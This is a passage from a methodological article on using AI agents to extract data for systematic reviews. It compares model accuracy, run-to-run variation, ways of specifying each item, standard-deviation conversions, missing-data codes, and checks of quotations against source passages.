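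Most of the items behind the 45.7% were descriptions rather than single values, and two people summarising an intervention would also include different details, so the figure isn't an error rate in the usual sense. Another 2025 test, *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, rated Elicit's answers as complete in 80 of 90 cases, but it covered only study design, population and one item specific to each review.

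Elicit itself reports a higher figure, 96% accuracy on methods, participants and interventions, but this doesn't cover outcome numbers. It also cites a randomised noninferiority trial, which tests whether one method is worse than another by more than a set margin. In that trial, Elicit's "hallucination rate" of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. Elicit doesn't explain in its announcement what the trial randomised, what counted as a hallucination or who paid for the trial.

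The same set of entries could have a hallucination rate of 1% by one definition and 10% by another. Lu and colleagues count any entry as a hallucination if the reference has nothing in that place. This includes correct values that the human extractors missed, but not wrong numbers for an item the reference does fill in. The April 2025 researchers classed wrong numbers as hallucinations, including a control group of 32 people that should have been 17. The narrowest definition would cover only numbers that appear nowhere in the paper and don't follow from it.

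### Which items agents get right

Items such as the year of publication and the study design cause the fewest problems. Outcomes tend to be harder to extract, as *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) found with three older models on 36 studies. The table shows that paper's results for one of the models, ChatGPT-4o, alongside results from the newer tests.

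| Item | Model | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Author, year, journal and design | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both right | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Clinical outcomes | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both right | 96 of 112 (85.7%) |
| Details of repeat surgery | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both right | 44 of 64 (68.8%) |
| Background characteristics | ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% |
| Outcome data | ChatGPT-4o | 64.4% |
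| Calcium-binding constants | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, average | 97.1% |
| Form of the troponin protein | All seven models in the same test, average | 80.7% |

In the last two rows, unlike the rest, the numbers were easier than the descriptions, but Romanov and colleagues gave credit if the right constant appeared anywhere among the rows a model returned. These models find numbers in a paper easily but have more trouble establishing which experiment each number belongs to. In a clinical trial, the equivalent task is choosing the right group, time point and analysis. Outcome items in medical reviews usually require both finding the number and making that choice, which probably explains much of their lower accuracy.

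Extraction agents aren't always less accurate on outcomes than on patient characteristics, though. In the ibuprofen trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.93 for patient characteristics and 0.79 for yes-or-no outcomes. But in the gum disease trials, its F1 was about 0.82 for both patient characteristics and outcomes measured on a scale.

Tables that cover several groups and time points are hard to extract. Kosuri and colleagues found 75 cases in which a model left out an entire row, such as a subgroup or a later time point. The farming papers have tables with nested headings and give units only in captions or footnotes, and a model must match each crop mixture with two plots where the crops grew alone.

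There is less evidence about extraction from figures. The 2024 version of Elicit couldn't read them, but the company now advertises extraction from charts and diagrams. Lu and colleagues excluded information available only in images. In the physiology test, two papers existed only as scanned pages, and the text-recognition software corrupted the exponents. Misreading $10^6$ as $10^5$ makes a value ten times too small, and the language model can't detect the error from the text alone.

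Judgements are the hardest items to mark because people disagree about them too. Accuracy on the modelling papers ranged from 32.4% to 100% across items and was lower for the more complex or subjective ones. Pairs of human reviewers had agreed on only 74% of entries before adjudication. Romanov and colleagues also had two researchers and seven models answer yes or no to whether ten papers on organoids (miniature lab-grown tissues) met each of 23 reporting criteria. The researchers agreed with each other on 79.1% of the answers. A model's average agreement with the two researchers could not exceed 89.6%, because its answer can match only one of them when they differ. The seven models averaged 81.1%.

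### How much the answers change from run to run

A language model can give different answers to the same question about the same paper. The table shows how much this affected accuracy in the physiology test, where Romanov and colleagues ran each model five times. In the last column, an item counts as right if the model got it right in at least three of the five runs.

| Model | Worst run | Best run | Mean | Majority of five |
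|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.2% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.9% | 91.9% | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.5% | 93.0% | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4% | 95.2% | 82.5% | 89.0% |

A single run of Kimi K2.6 could have given an accuracy of 95% or 78%, a difference of 46 items out of 273. GPT-5.5 varied by only 7 items between runs. Taking the majority answer across runs helped the unstable models most and did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy.

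Across all seven models, 76.4% of items were right in every run, 4.4% were wrong in every run and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. Repeating the extraction can expose errors in that last group, but not errors where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Disagreement between runs is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. In the organoid test, when all five runs of a model gave the same answer, it matched the human consensus 93.2% of the time. The majority answer matched 65.0% of the time when the runs split four to one, and 55.2% when they split three to two. A majority vote among five different models agreed with the human consensus more often (93.3%) than a vote among five runs of one model (89.2%). Different models often fail on different papers. For example, on one physiology paper Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%.

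These tests used the models' public websites, where users can't set the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness in each answer. The April 2025 study set it to zero, and only the formatting changed in its preliminary reruns. The comparison of GPT-5.0 and GPT-4.1 on modelling papers used the default temperature of 1.0 and ran each model once, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

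### Why agents can invent little and still miss a lot

Agents invent data and omit data for different reasons. Developers commonly instruct an agent to leave an item blank if it can't find the value, which prevents many guesses. If the parsing software has lost a table, or the search step hasn't passed on the right page, an agent that follows this instruction will omit the data rather than invent it, which lowers its recall but not its precision.

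*Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications* gives a clear example from chemistry, based on repeated extraction from 21 papers.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 5% | 26% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered about the same number of wrong values, but GPT-4o left out more than a quarter of the data. Its precision was 93.3% and its recall 68.7%. A test that counted only wrong values would score the two models about equally.

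Missing data also accounted for 87.8% of errors in the April 2025 test, and incorrect values for 10.3%. Errors were more evenly split among the newer models that Kosuri and colleagues tested. Of the 298 errors they attributed to the models, 138 were omissions and 160 came from confusing groups, time points, populations or denominators. Kosuri and colleagues list no category for invented numbers.

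Asking an agent again about items it left empty can make its extraction worse. The GPT-4o system was tested with a method that requested four items at a time and then asked again about each one it had left empty. On trials of insomnia therapy, the share of available values that it got right barely changed, from 73.5% to 72.8%. But it left empty only 2.8% of the items that the human extractors had left empty, down from 70.4%. On the ten trials from the Claude 2 experiment, where few values were missing, the same method raised accuracy from 84.4% to 96.3%.

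## Specifying each item: what may be copied and what must be inferred

Reviewers should write down what each item means, when the extraction agent may calculate or interpret a value, and what it should enter when it finds nothing. They should do this before the agent runs, because a model tends to continue where a human colleague would stop and ask. In the organoid test by Romanov and colleagues, one of the ten papers was a concept paper, and only one of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed this out.

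### Defining an item

The table shows a specification for one item in an invented review of migraine drugs.

| Part of the definition | Specification |
|---|---|
| Value wanted | Standard deviation of quality-of-life scores |
| Population | All adults in the trial, not a subgroup |
| Group | People assigned to the new drug |
| Outcome | Score on a 0–50 questionnaire (higher is better) at follow-up, not the change from baseline |
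| Time point | 12 weeks, or the nearest time between 8 and 16 weeks |
| Analysis set | Everyone randomised; failing that, everyone who took at least one dose; never only those who followed the protocol |
| Unit | Points on the questionnaire |
| Order of sources | Results tables in the main article, then its text, then the trial's registry entry, then the abstract |

The analysis set depends on the review's question. Higgins and colleagues explain that most Cochrane reviews aim to estimate the effect of assigning people to a treatment, which requires analysing everyone randomised, while some aim to estimate the effect of adhering to it. They also warn that a report's group total may be the number randomised or only the number measured. A reported improvement rate of 33% means 10 people improved if it refers to all 30 randomised, but 8 if it refers to the 24 who attended the final visit.

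The outcome definition has to specify whether to count people or events. Higgins and colleagues give the example of 18 heart attacks among 157 patients. If 12 patients had one heart attack and 3 had two, the correct entry for a risk ratio is 15 out of 157, but 18 out of 157 looks just as plausible.

No single order of preference among sources suits every review. In some of the hardest physiology papers that Romanov and colleagues used, the correct value was in the text, while the tables listed other constants that sometimes contradicted it. An instruction to prefer tables would have produced errors for those papers. Trial registries can be incomplete, since they may list only the harms that affected at least 5% of participants.

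Telling an agent which outcomes to look for can make a large difference. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) describes the test on 58 trials in which prompts written for each medical subject raised recall. The general prompt asked for all relevant outcomes, while the tailored prompts named them, for example bone density at the hip and lower spine. The table shows recall for statistical results.

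| Model | General prompt | Tailored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Grok-3 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The reference standard contained only the outcomes that the published meta-analyses had used, so a model with the general prompt had to guess which outcomes the researchers wanted. For items about study quality, such as randomisation and masking, the tailored prompts raised recall by less than 0.03. Trial reports describe these features in fairly standard terms, so these items needed less explanation.

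A review protocol is usually too general to serve as the specification. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10 documents, each with the protocol of a review of planning policy and health. They then tested a second version with definitions, step-by-step instructions and examples of finished extractions added. Accuracy rose from 83% to 100% for authors, year and title, but only from 10% to 16% for items such as a policy's strengths and weaknesses. For these harder items, a human reviewer had extracted 206 relevant passages, while the model found 26 with the protocol alone and 47 with the added material. These items called for every relevant passage in a document, so even a much better specification might not have been enough.

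### Three kinds of value

An agent can obtain a value by copying it, calculating it or judging it, and each method needs different evidence.

| Kind of value | Example | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Number of people with nausea | The value as printed and the passage |
| Calculated | Standard deviation from a confidence interval | Every input with its passage, and the name of the formula |
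| Judged | Whether the trial concealed the next assignment from recruiting staff | The passage and the rule that turns it into an answer |

The same item can be reported in one study and calculated in the next, so the agent has to label each entry rather than each column. The specification lists which methods the agent may use for each item.

Li and colleagues strongly recommend collecting outcome data in the format the report uses and converting them later. They also want the stored data to distinguish clearly between numbers from a source and numbers from a calculation. Cochrane's *Data Collection Form Template* (2019) likewise has one field for the results as reported and another for reanalysed results.

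The agent should leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. Even if a model calculates correctly, a bare result doesn't show which inputs or formula the model used. Li and colleagues recommend doing conversions by computer because it leaves a permanent record of the original numbers, the calculation and the result. A checker can then compare the inputs with the report without redoing the calculation.

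### Converting to a standard deviation

Meta-analyses of scores need a standard deviation for each group, but many reports give a standard error or a confidence interval instead. For a group of $n$ people, the conversion from a standard error is

$$SD = SE \times \sqrt{n}$$

For a 95% confidence interval around the group's mean, it is

$$SD = \sqrt{n} \times \frac{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}{2t}$$

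In groups of more than about 100 people, $2t$ is 3.92 for a 95% interval, 3.29 for a 90% interval and 5.15 for a 99% interval. For smaller groups, $t$ comes from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom and is slightly larger. Higgins and colleagues advise using the t distribution for groups of fewer than 60, and for groups of 60 to 100 if the report doesn't make clear which method its authors used.

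Their worked example has a group of 25 people with a mean of 32.1 and a 95% confidence interval of 30.0 to 34.2. If these were the scores in the migraine trial, the agent would record the following (the quoted sentence is invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Passage | "Mean score at 12 weeks was 32.1 (95% CI 30.0 to 34.2; n = 25)" |
| Inputs | Lower limit 30.0; upper limit 34.2; mean 32.1; n = 25 |
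| Formula | Standard deviation from the 95% confidence interval of one group's mean |

The code first checks that the interval is symmetrical, and it is, since both limits are 2.1 from the mean. For 24 degrees of freedom $t$ is 2.064, so

$$SD = \sqrt{25} \times \frac{34.2-30.0}{2 \times 2.064} = 5.09$$

The large-group divisor of 3.92 would have given 5.36, which is 5% too high. Because the printed limits are rounded, the true width of the interval could be anything from 4.1 to 4.3, so the standard deviation could lie between 4.97 and 5.21. A checker who compares the result with a published table shouldn't count a difference as an error if both values fall within that range.

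An asymmetrical interval usually means the trial's researchers transformed the data. Higgins and colleagues cite a vaccine trial with an average antibody level of 24 and an interval of 17 to 34, so the limits are 7 below and 10 above the average. The researchers had calculated the interval on a logarithmic scale, so the formula works only with the logarithms of these values.

Both formulas also require the standard error or interval to belong to a single group. Reports often give it for the difference between two groups instead, and the conversion is then

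$$SD = \frac{SE}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}}$$

Dividing the standard error of a difference between two group means by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) gives the groups' standard deviation, assuming it is the same in both. With groups of 25 and 22 and a standard error of 1.37, the result is 4.7. Mistaking 1.37 for the standard error of one group's mean and multiplying it by √25 gives nearly 7. Code can't detect this mistake from the numbers alone, so the quoted passage has to include the words that identify what the standard error refers to.

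The specification should also rule out unreliable conversions. An interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores, is about 1.35 standard deviations wide, but only in large groups with a roughly normal distribution. Higgins and colleagues advise against estimating a standard deviation from the full range, because the range grows with the number of people. If a report gives nothing usable, reviewers can borrow a standard deviation from similar studies. That is an assumption, so the agent should enter "not reported" and leave the decision to the reviewers.

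### Recording a judgement

A judged item needs a rule that two people would apply the same way. For the item on concealed assignment, the rule might be: "Enter 'yes' if a central office assigned participants or if staff used sealed, opaque, numbered envelopes. Enter 'cannot tell' if the report says only that the trial was randomised." The agent records the passage it relied on and the part of the rule it applied. A checker who disagrees can then see whether the agent misread the report or the rule was badly written.

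Li and colleagues recommend closed questions with a fixed list of answers, including "other, specify". But people and models using the list also need to know how to choose between its answers. Achterberg and colleagues gave three models fixed lists for 15 items and compared their answers with those of two researchers on 10 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The researchers' kappa with each other was 0.93, while the two larger models scored between 0.75 and 0.78 against them. Achterberg and colleagues attribute the gap to the researchers' discussions of what the items meant, which the prompts couldn't fully capture. If they are right, reviewers should add every decision from such discussions to the rules.

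### Codes for missing data

An empty cell can mean several things that lead to different actions. Under Cochrane's template, extractors should record missing information explicitly, so that nobody thinks they forgot the item. An agent needs at least the first four codes below, and the fifth is useful for unclear reports.

| Code | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as zero | The report states or entails that nobody had the event. | The zero goes into the analysis. |
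| Not reported | The agent could read the whole report, which doesn't give the value. | Reviewers try other sources or ask the study's authors. |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise, such as the length of the break between treatments when each person had only one. | Nobody needs to do anything. |
| Could not be read | A page, table or figure didn't reach the model in usable form. | A person opens the original document. |
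| Cannot tell | The report covers the matter but is ambiguous. | Reviewers ask the study's authors. |

Xu and colleagues described the zero-assumption error, which is confusing "not reported" with zero. Li and colleagues advise reviewers to assume that a report that doesn't mention adverse events has left them out. If a registry entry lists only harms that affected at least 5% of participants, an unlisted harm in a group of 100 affected between zero and four people, so recording zero would still be a guess. By contrast, "no serious adverse events occurred" does entail zero deaths, though it doesn't show whether anyone had a mild headache.

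Recording an item as "not reported" when it could not be read hides a technical failure. An agent may see no sign of a table that the parsing software dropped, so the software has to pass on warnings, such as when a page has no text or a table caption has no table beneath it.

Researchers have tested agents' handling of missing values less thoroughly than their handling of available ones. In the first test of Claude 2 that Gartlehner describes, the model correctly identified every missing value, but only three of the 160 items had one. This result may not hold for other methods, since repeated questions in the later experiment with GPT-4o led the system to fill in most of the items that should have stayed empty.

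### How much inference to allow

The strictest policy is to accept only values that the agent can quote. This prevents many invented values, but it also excludes values that follow from the report without appearing in it. If a trial randomised 60 people to two groups and put 32 in one, the other had 28, but the policy would reject that number if the report never states it. It would also reject calculated standard deviations, which were among the values that the models in Kosuri and colleagues' test failed to supply.

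Li, Mathrani and Susnjak's general prompt told the models not to infer or estimate, and the models often left data out. This is consistent with strict rules causing omissions but doesn't prove it, because the researchers never ran the same prompt without the ban. Naming the outcomes in the prompt recovered much of the missing data, so vague instructions were probably a large part of the problem.

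If an agent is free to infer values, readers can't tell from the table which numbers were copied, calculated or guessed. For example, an agent may enter a duration of 12 weeks because trials of this kind usually last that long, even though the report never gives the duration. The entry may be correct, but it lacks source fidelity.

Xue and colleagues take a middle course by allowing a value if the text states or "necessarily implies" it. A reviewer can test this by asking whether the value could be different while everything in the report remained true. The 28 passes because no other number fits, but the 12 weeks fails, as does an entry of "outcome assessors masked" for a trial that the report calls "double-blind", since the term doesn't establish who was masked. The agent should quote the passages that the inference starts from and explain the step, and the software should check those passages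 instead of searching for the result. If reviewers also want the agent's best guesses, they can keep them in a separate field that is not used in the analysis.

ReviewPilot combines this policy with written coding rules for borderline cases. Depending on the model, its F1 was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points higher than that of a single prompt without the rules. The difference was larger on a stricter measure, which requires a completely correct answer and at least one quotation that the software can find in the paper. On this measure, ReviewPilot scored 70% to 71% and the single prompt 53% to 56%. However, Xue and colleagues had refined ReviewPilot on the same collection of papers, and it differed from the single prompt in other ways too, so the coding rules may not account for the whole gain.

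### Piloting the specification

Reviewers rarely anticipate every problem, so they need to try the specification on a few papers first. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires Cochrane reviews to use a piloted form. Li and colleagues recommend that several people extract data from at least a few articles, compare the results with the source and revise unclear instructions. If the changes are large, they should repeat the exercise on new articles. Even when an agent will extract the data, at least two people should do this pilot by hand, because their disagreements show where the specification is ambiguous. If only the agent does the pilot, it can misread an item the same way each time, and reviewers can mistake that consistency for a clear definition.

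Disagreements between reviewers may come from a small number of items. In Romanov and colleagues' organoid test, 7 of the 23 criteria accounted for two thirds of the disagreements between the two human reviewers. Rewriting those seven criteria would probably have helped more than revising the other 16.

The pilot papers should include difficult cases: a trial with three groups, a report with missing results, a scanned article, and an old paper with outdated terms. Romanov and colleagues found that models that follow instructions closely, such as Claude Opus 4.7, had trouble with papers from the 1980s when the prompt didn't cover the older terminology.

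A model can write the first draft of a specification. Romanov and colleagues divided their expert's instructions into 38 components, including the order of sources, calculations, special cases, worked examples and rules for conflicting data. The instructions that GPT-5.5 wrote for itself scored 88% for covering these components, yet GPT-5.5 and the other six models all extracted data less accurately with their own instructions than with the expert's. Averaged across the models, accuracy fell most for the measurement method (27.5 points), where the expert had given detailed guidance on interpreting the experiments. Models whose instructions covered the components better weren't reliably more accurate, though seven models are too few to rule out a link. Reviewers therefore can't approve a specification just by checking what it covers, and have to look at the entries it produces.

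Piloting won't catch everything, and Li and colleagues note that reviewers may have to revise the form after extraction has begun and return to reports they have already finished. An agent can redo those reports with little effort, but only if the reviewers know which entries came from the old instructions, so each entry should carry the version number of the specification used to produce it. Similarly, when a researcher changes a confirmed setting, ReviewPilot marks the affected results as outdated until the agent has run again.

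## Checking a value against a quoted passage

If an extraction agent supplies a quotation with every value, reviewers can check the evidence without rereading the whole report. Software can check whether the quoted passage appears in the report, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the value. Leading models now nearly always quote accurately, but the passages they quote often don't provide enough support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 answered clinical questions from treatment guidelines. All of its quotations were genuine, but they fully supported only 37.8% of the statements they accompanied.

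### The procedure step by step

| Step | What happens | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Return the evidence | The agent gives a value, a word-for-word quotation and a location, such as a page or table number. | The entry has evidence that someone can check. |
| 2. Normalise | Software removes differences in typesetting from the quotation and the report. | Nothing by itself, but it prevents false alarms. |
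| 3. Look for an exact match | Software searches the report for the whole quotation. | The passage is in the text that the software searched. |
| 4. Look for an approximate match | If step 3 fails, software finds the most similar passage and accepts it above a set threshold. | The text contains something similar, which may differ by a digit or a "not". |
| 5. Find the value | Software looks for the value inside the quotation. | The number is in the passage, though it may measure something else. |
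| 6. Check support | A person or a second model reads the passage and decides whether it bears out the value. | The passage supports the value, as far as the checker can tell. |

Normalisation is necessary because text extracted from a PDF rarely matches what a reader sees. Words broken at the end of a line keep their hyphens, "fi" may be a single character (a ligature), and spaces may be added or lost. The same number may appear as 1,234 in one version and 1234 in another, and some journals print a raised decimal point. However, normalisation must not remove characters that affect a value. For example, stripping out all punctuation turns −1.8 into 18.

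Zhang and colleagues also accept a quotation that replaces words in the middle with an ellipsis. This is risky because the omission can change the meaning. For example, an agent could shorten the invented sentence from the granisetron form, "Nausea occurred in 3 of 30 patients on granisetron and 10 of 30 on placebo", to "3 of 30 patients … on placebo". Both fragments are genuine, but together they give the wrong count for placebo, so a checker needs to see the omitted words.

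In step 5, the software has to compare whole numbers, because a search for the character 3 also finds it in 30. It searches for the inputs of a calculated value, but the passage may contain nothing to search for if the value was a judgment. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which deals with business documents, adds a search for a label near the value, such as "Total:", and gives a lower score to a number in the wrong role. In a trial report, the label might be a column heading such as "Placebo".

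The next table shows the checks on two entries for the number of placebo participants with nausea. In the parsed report, a line break splits "patients" into "pa-" and "tients".

| | Correct entry | Wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 12 |
| End of the quotation | "… and 10 of 30 on placebo" | "… and 12 of 30 on placebo" |
| Exact match before normalisation | No | No |
| Exact match after normalisation | Yes | No |
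| Approximate match | Not needed | 98.6% similar |
| Value found in the quotation | Yes | Yes |
| Support check | The passage gives 10 for placebo. | The agent's version of the passage gives 12 for placebo. |

An exact-match rule rejects the wrong entry, but approximate matching lets it pass every step because the support checker has read the agent's altered sentence. Two changes would prevent this. The software can require every number in the quotation to match exactly, even if it tolerates differences in the words. It can also show the support checker the passage from the report instead of the agent's copy.

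### Where to set the threshold

Programs for approximate matching commonly calculate similarity as

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of characters or words that match and $T$ is the total number in both texts. The nausea sentence has 74 characters. With one digit changed, 73 match, so the similarity is 146/148, or 98.6%. Counted by words, 14 of 15 match and the similarity is 93%. "The difference was significant" and "The difference was not significant" are 94% similar by characters.

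Numbers need a separate test because no practical threshold catches a wrong digit in a long sentence. For words, a low threshold lets invented passages through and a high one rejects genuine ones. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a manual check of three thresholds on 115 citations. The task was to match paper titles, not quotations, but it involves the same trade-off. The figures in the last row follow from the paper's reported accuracy and recall.

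| Similarity required | Invented citations accepted | Real citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1 |
| 90% | 8 | 3 |
| 95% | About 5 | 6 |

The best threshold depends on whether wrongly accepting an entry or wrongly rejecting one does more harm. A strict threshold wastes only a few minutes if a person will look at every rejected entry, but it loses good data if the software deletes rejected entries. Thresholds vary widely between systems. The tool described in *OpenNovelty* (2026), which judges whether research papers are original, accepts quotations with a confidence score above 0.6.

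### False alarms from tables and figures

A quotation can fail to match because the agent and the checking software worked from different versions of the document. This probably explains many of the failures in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,000 climate-science papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 39,964 facts, such as which ocean model is part of a larger climate model, and gave a supporting passage for each. The researchers called a passage a hallucination if its similarity to the paper's text fell below a threshold.

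| Similarity required | Unmatched, all passages | Unmatched, leaving out passages that describe tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Relaxing the threshold from 80% to 70% lowers the measured hallucination rate by a fifth, while leaving out tables and figures lowers it by at least four fifths. Gemini read the PDF pages directly, but the matching software searched a transcript made by olmOCR, a separate text-recognition model, and two programs can turn the same table into quite different strings of text. Instructing Gemini to replace words such as "it" and "this model" with full names also caused mismatches, because a passage changed in this way is no longer a word-for-word quotation.

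The lower rates may be no more accurate, because Acharya and colleagues report no manual check of the passages they left out, and some may really have been invented. Trial reports also present many of their results in tables, so a rate that covers only prose is of little use for judging the numbers a meta-analysis needs.

Deleting every unmatched entry would discard correct data. The climate pipeline deleted 1,014 facts because it couldn't find their quoted passages, and a second model classified 835 of them (82%) as correct. But that model was given only the fact and the quoted passage, so it would also have accepted an invented passage that fitted the fact. Some of the 835 may therefore be wrong, and identifying them would require checking the original papers.

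Reviewers can avoid many false alarms by searching the same text that the agent read. For a table, they can have the agent return the row heading, column heading and cell separately, so that the software doesn't have to match a whole row as if it were a sentence. Entries that still fail should go to a person. When *OpenNovelty* finds that an earlier paper undermines a claim of originality but can't verify the supporting quotation, it downgrades the finding instead of discarding it.

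### A filter applied to millions of values

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, tested quotations on a much larger scale. The model MiMo v2.5 searched descriptions of 409,880 tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets for up to 25 traits each, such as size, growth rate and toxicity. The software stored a value only if it found an exact match for the supporting quotation. It also checked values against permitted lists and ranges.

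| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,745,167 | 52.99% |
| Rejected because the quotation wasn't found | 1,025,226 | 9.46% |
| Rejected because the trait or value wasn't permitted | 9,546 | 0.09% |
| Left blank by the model | 4,062,439 | 37.47% |

The 9.46% understates how often the quotations failed, because the total includes items that the model left blank. The filter rejected 15.1% of the values the model entered because of an unmatched quotation. Some of these rejections may have been false alarms, since an exact-match rule rejects a genuine passage if even one character differs.

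After removing duplicates, Wang searched again for the quotations in 5,427,588 stored records and found 90.12% of them. The figure should have been close to 100%, as every record had already passed an exact-match filter. Wang gives two reasons for the 536,231 failures:

- The model had taken some quotations from structured summary fields, such as a species' status under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The later search covered only the prose descriptions. The CITES item alone accounts for 198,840 failures, and without it the match rate rises to 93.49%.
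- The database added a backslash before every quotation mark when it converted the descriptions to plain text. A passage containing "silver" in quotation marks therefore no longer matched, even though it was there.

These reasons are plausible but don't explain all the failures. Only about 246,000 records cite the summary fields, so at least 290,000 failures must have another cause. Wang doesn't count how many came from the added backslashes. He also says the original filter searched the same prose descriptions, which can't be quite right if quotations from other fields passed it. The filter and the audit evidently applied different rules or searched different text.

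Another 62,293 stored records have no quotation. Wang doesn't explain how they passed, but the check may have used a simple text search, which counts an empty quotation as present in every text. Software should reject empty quotations and flag very short ones, since a quotation of "10 of 30" could match several outcomes in the same trial. Recording where each match was found, and in which version of the text, would also make a later audit easier to interpret.

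Wang then read 100 records and judged that the quotation supported the value in all of them. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 96.3%. At that rate, roughly 190,000 values in the five million or so records he sampled from would be unsupported. He was the only rater, knew how the pipeline worked, and left out the four traits most important for safety, including toxicity. In a separate check of 50 toxicity records, he accepted all 50.

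Another language model, from the Qwen family, had written the descriptions, which is a deeper problem. A matching quotation shows that MiMo copied what Qwen wrote, but not that any botanist or zoologist reported it. Wang states this limitation and leaves the accuracy of the descriptions to a separate paper. Reviewers face the same problem if they check an agent's quotations against an AI-written summary of a trial, so they need to check them against the trial report.

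### Whether the passage supports the value

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to attach a quotation to every claim. The study measured separately whether the quotations were genuine and whether they supported the claims. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged support from the claim and its quotations alone. The table shows six of the 14 models.

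| Model | Quotations found in the guideline | Claims with a genuine quotation that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 33.8% |

Most of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims that lacked full support were partly supported. For 99.7% of its quoted claims, the quotation supported at least part of the claim. In one partly supported claim, the model advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation didn't mention 12 weeks. Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and long sentences need more evidence, but it also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

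The missing evidence was usually nearby. When DeepSeek searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of all Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most models also did better after the researchers told them to quote support for every point. So a failed support check often means that the agent quoted too little, not that its answer was wrong.

Quoted text has to support the definition of a table entry's item as well as its value. The nausea sentence gives both counts but not the period they cover, which is the first 24 hours. That detail might appear only in the report's methods section, in which case an agent has to quote that passage too.

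A second model can do much of this checking cheaply. On 70 cases, DeepSeek's verdicts agreed with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.85), though both raters were among the paper's authors. In the climate study, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 27,900 facts for about $3, compared with about $400 for the extraction.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was far too strict. It rejected 4,573 facts, and in a sample that three experts also assessed, at least two of the three accepted 79% of the facts it had rejected. For example, it rejected a fact that the experts accepted, where the passage said that the land component had been upgraded to CLM4.0 but didn't name the climate model it belonged to. The experts accepted 625 of 631 entries that passed all the checks. A second model is therefore more useful for choosing which entries a person should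 look at than for deleting entries.

### Quotations that change from run to run

An agent may give the same answer twice but cite different evidence for it. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit on papers from seven reviews in ecology, evolution and environmental science. They extracted 536 values, repeated the extraction from a second user account, and repeated it again in June 2025 after Elicit had switched to a "high-accuracy" mode. The table compares each repeat with the first run.

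| | Second account | High-accuracy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Same value | 476 (89%) | 412 (77%) |
| Same quotation | 200 (37%) | 51 (10%) |
| Different quotation | 248 (46%) | 412 (77%) |
| Quotation missing from at least one run | 88 (16%) | 73 (14%) |

The paper's abstract gives 46% as the share of quotations that agreed between the two accounts, but 46% is the share that differed. By the paper's counts, 37% agreed, or 45% excluding cases with a missing quotation. The high-accuracy column compares two versions of the software, so it shows the effect of an upgrade as well as ordinary variation.

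A different quotation can be just as good. A paper may give its study species in the title, the abstract and the methods, and any of the three would do. Lagisz and colleagues compared the quotations with each other but didn't measure how many were genuine or supported the value. Their results show that a checker's approval of a quotation applies only to the run that produced that quotation. If a team runs the agent again, it should keep the old evidence alongside the new and recheck any quotation that has changed.

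Having a quotation also doesn't make a value more likely to be right. The first run lacked quotations for 72 values and the high-accuracy run for only 2, yet agreement with the human-extracted data was 86.6% in the first run and 82.1% in the high-accuracy run. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers left out the numbers that go into a meta-analysis.

### Quotations found after the answer

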